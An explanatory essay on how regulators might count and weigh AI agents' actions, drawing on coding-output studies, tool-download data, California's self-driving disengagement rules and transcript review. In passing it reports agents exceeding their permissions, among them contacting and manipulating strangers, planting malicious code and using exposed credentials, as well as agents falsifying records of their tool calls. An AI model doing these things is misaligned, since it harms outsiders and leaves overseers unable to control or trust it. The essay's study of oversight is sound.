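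Even without manipulation, the choice of unit can make a rate look alarming or negligible. If each of AISI's runs had involved 1,000 tool calls, the 19 unsanctioned actions would have been 0.016 per cent of the calls, even though 8 per cent of runs were affected. Anthropic acknowledges a similar distortion in its figures. It sampled individual tool calls, so an agent that edits a file 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single payment.

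Completed tasks, customers served or money transferred would be harder to inflate, because they involve somebody outside the company. An operator could still split one task into ten, so the regulator would need to define a task as carefully as an action.

### More activity than output

Activity often can't do much harm or good unless its results reach someone. Software development has the best data on this. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

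| What the researchers counted | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The researchers also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had generally grown, but total use of those apps in their first three months had not. A regulator who estimated the risk from faulty software by counting lines of code would think the risk had grown seventeenfold, even though releases had grown by less than a third. A company that ranked its programmers by lines of code or tokens used would have the same problem, and would also give them a reason to run agents just to look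 productive.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Those stages also limit harm, since a bug that nobody releases can't affect users. In AISI's worst case, a human reviewer stopped the malicious code. But an agent can also do harm before release, for example by deleting a company's data while writing a program that is never released. Counting releases would miss that harm.

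The study is limited as evidence about agents in general because it relies mainly on public projects, leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, and has only ratings and downloads as measures of quality. The researchers warn that the figures may not apply outside software.

Simple counts of agents' work have grown much faster than releases in the study. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. It notes that such measures don't show how much more usable software there is. Part of the growth could also come from better labelling. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that a significant amount of agents' activity still goes undetected. It also reports that some users have extremely high levels of agent activity, so a total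 may largely reflect a few very busy accounts.

### More tools that act

The mix of actions can also change while the total stays the same. Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, and used a language model to sort them by whether they read information, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, their share rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

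If the tool calls themselves followed this pattern, every million calls would have included 270,000 to acting tools at the start and 650,000 at the end. A regulator who saw only the total would have missed a 2.4-fold increase in the calls that can do direct damage.

The downloads are weak evidence of how often agents call tools, however, because an agent may call a downloaded tool a million times or never. Tools come in packages, and Stein counted each download of a package as one use of every tool in it. He had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages. He suggests the data may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what companies use every day.

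The category of acting tools is also broad. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An agent can use a browser to read the news or to empty a bank account, and both would count as use of an acting tool. Stein tried to rate the stakes with a survey in which American workers said how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most acting tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as administering computer systems. Finance was an exception, and the number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

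### California's count of disengagements

California tried a count of this kind for self-driving cars and later abandoned it. For years, the state required companies testing such cars to report every disengagement. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it.

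The number of disengagements depended on how cautious the test drivers were. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 100 times without a collision. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 10 times and have two collisions. The second company has a tenth of the disengagements but a worse safety record. A company that wanted a low count had a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

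The reports could also be vague. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, welcomed the efforts of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to make eight companies clarify their reports for 2017. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety. The objection seems right, although the Alliance's members had a reason to make it, since they would have had to do the reporting.

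The California DMV dropped the requirement in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. A test driver's takeover now counts only if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking, vehicles that become stuck, more details of collisions, and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

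These measures are closer to harm, but some of the earlier problems remain. Hard braking may be the right response to a child in the road, and the company has to decide whether a takeover followed a malfunction. The rules also still include a plain activity count, which requires a company to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles in each phase before moving on. Even if a company completed those miles without a collision, its true collision rate could be as high as one every 16,700 miles at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

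Interruptions of AI agents are about as ambiguous as disengagements. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. The experienced users were also twice as likely to let it work without approving each step. Their interruptions may therefore reflect closer attention. A regulator who treated frequent interruptions as evidence of an unsafe agent could discourage people from supervising it.

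### Weighting the actions

One remedy is to give serious actions more weight. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar calls. If 999 calls in a group had a risk of 1 and one had a risk of 10, the average would be 1.009, almost the same as if every call had a risk of 1. Anthropic warns that averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

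Adding up the ratings avoids this, but on a ten-point scale, ten harmless messages count as much as one attempt to plant malicious code. A scale from 1 to a million would reflect the difference better, but the total would then depend almost entirely on the ratings of the worst few actions, which can be unreliable. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, tests the classifier that allows or blocks actions by giving it the same case repeatedly. When the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the cause was usually an unclear policy.

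Reversibility is better defined than severity, but judging it may require facts that aren't in the log, such as whether a deleted file has a backup. A sequence of actions can also be harmful even if each action is harmless on its own. The agent in AISI's worst case opened accounts, wrote messages and proposed a change that the maintainer was free to decline. A reviewer who saw these steps separately might have rated most of them as minor and easy to undo.

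Permissions are the most promising basis for weights, because an auditor can check them before an agent acts. If 1,000 agents can each pay out at most $10,000 a day, they can't lose more than $10 million a day, whether they make ten payments or a million. This limit holds even if all the agents make the same mistake. It fails if an agent gets around it, and both July incidents show how this can happen. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download what the task required, and one used it to contact strangers. In the other, agents found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed. A list of intended permissions is therefore only a minimum estimate of what an agent can do, especially if it has a browser.

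### Counting selected actions and reviewing samples

A regulator could instead count only a few important kinds of action, such as large payments, permanent deletions, changes to access rights and messages to people outside the company. This removes the incentive to add trivial actions, at least if the regulator uses the total rather than a rate. Operators already make similar selections. Cursor says only a small share of its agents' actions need the classifier's review, because many commands are on an approved list or run in a closed environment.

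The list will have gaps. A company could split a large payment into small ones, and a new kind of harm will not be on the list until somebody has seen it. AISI had not seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way before, so a list written in June might not have included it.

Reviewing a sample of the work would catch some of what the list missed. The sample should consist of complete runs rather than single actions, so that the reviewer can see how the steps fit together. If AISI had reviewed 30 of its 122 runs at random, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 10 with unsanctioned actions, but only a 25 per cent chance of including the worst one. Random samples are therefore better for detecting a problem than for finding its most serious instance. A sensible scheme would review every run that included a selected action, plus a random sample of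 the others.

Reviewing transcripts is expensive. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. The team still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its automated search missed some cases of agents falsifying the record of their own tool calls. The transcripts were unusually long, so ordinary ones should cost less, but no regulator could examine every run of a large company's agents at anything like that price.

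### What a plain count is good for

Regulators can still use counts to decide where to look. The growth in payment tools is a good reason for a financial regulator to ask companies how they use these tools, even though it doesn't show that agents have lost anyone's money. Stein developed his monitoring partly in a trial with Britain's financial authorities, and he recommends it for early questions, before surveys, interviews and usage data.

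A sudden change in an action count can be informative even if nobody knows what the actions mean. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message on the main board. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated, so the expected number of messages was zero, and an automatic count could have triggered an alarm without anyone reading them. AISI similarly discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. The agents had by then been active for up to three days, which suggests that the alarm has to run while agents are working.

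In some cases the volume is itself the harm. Stein gives the example of agents that flood a government website or an emergency telephone line designed for people. Each request might be reasonable, so rating them one by one would not reveal the problem. An emergency service could limit automated calls, and would need only a way to recognise which callers are agents and a count of their calls.
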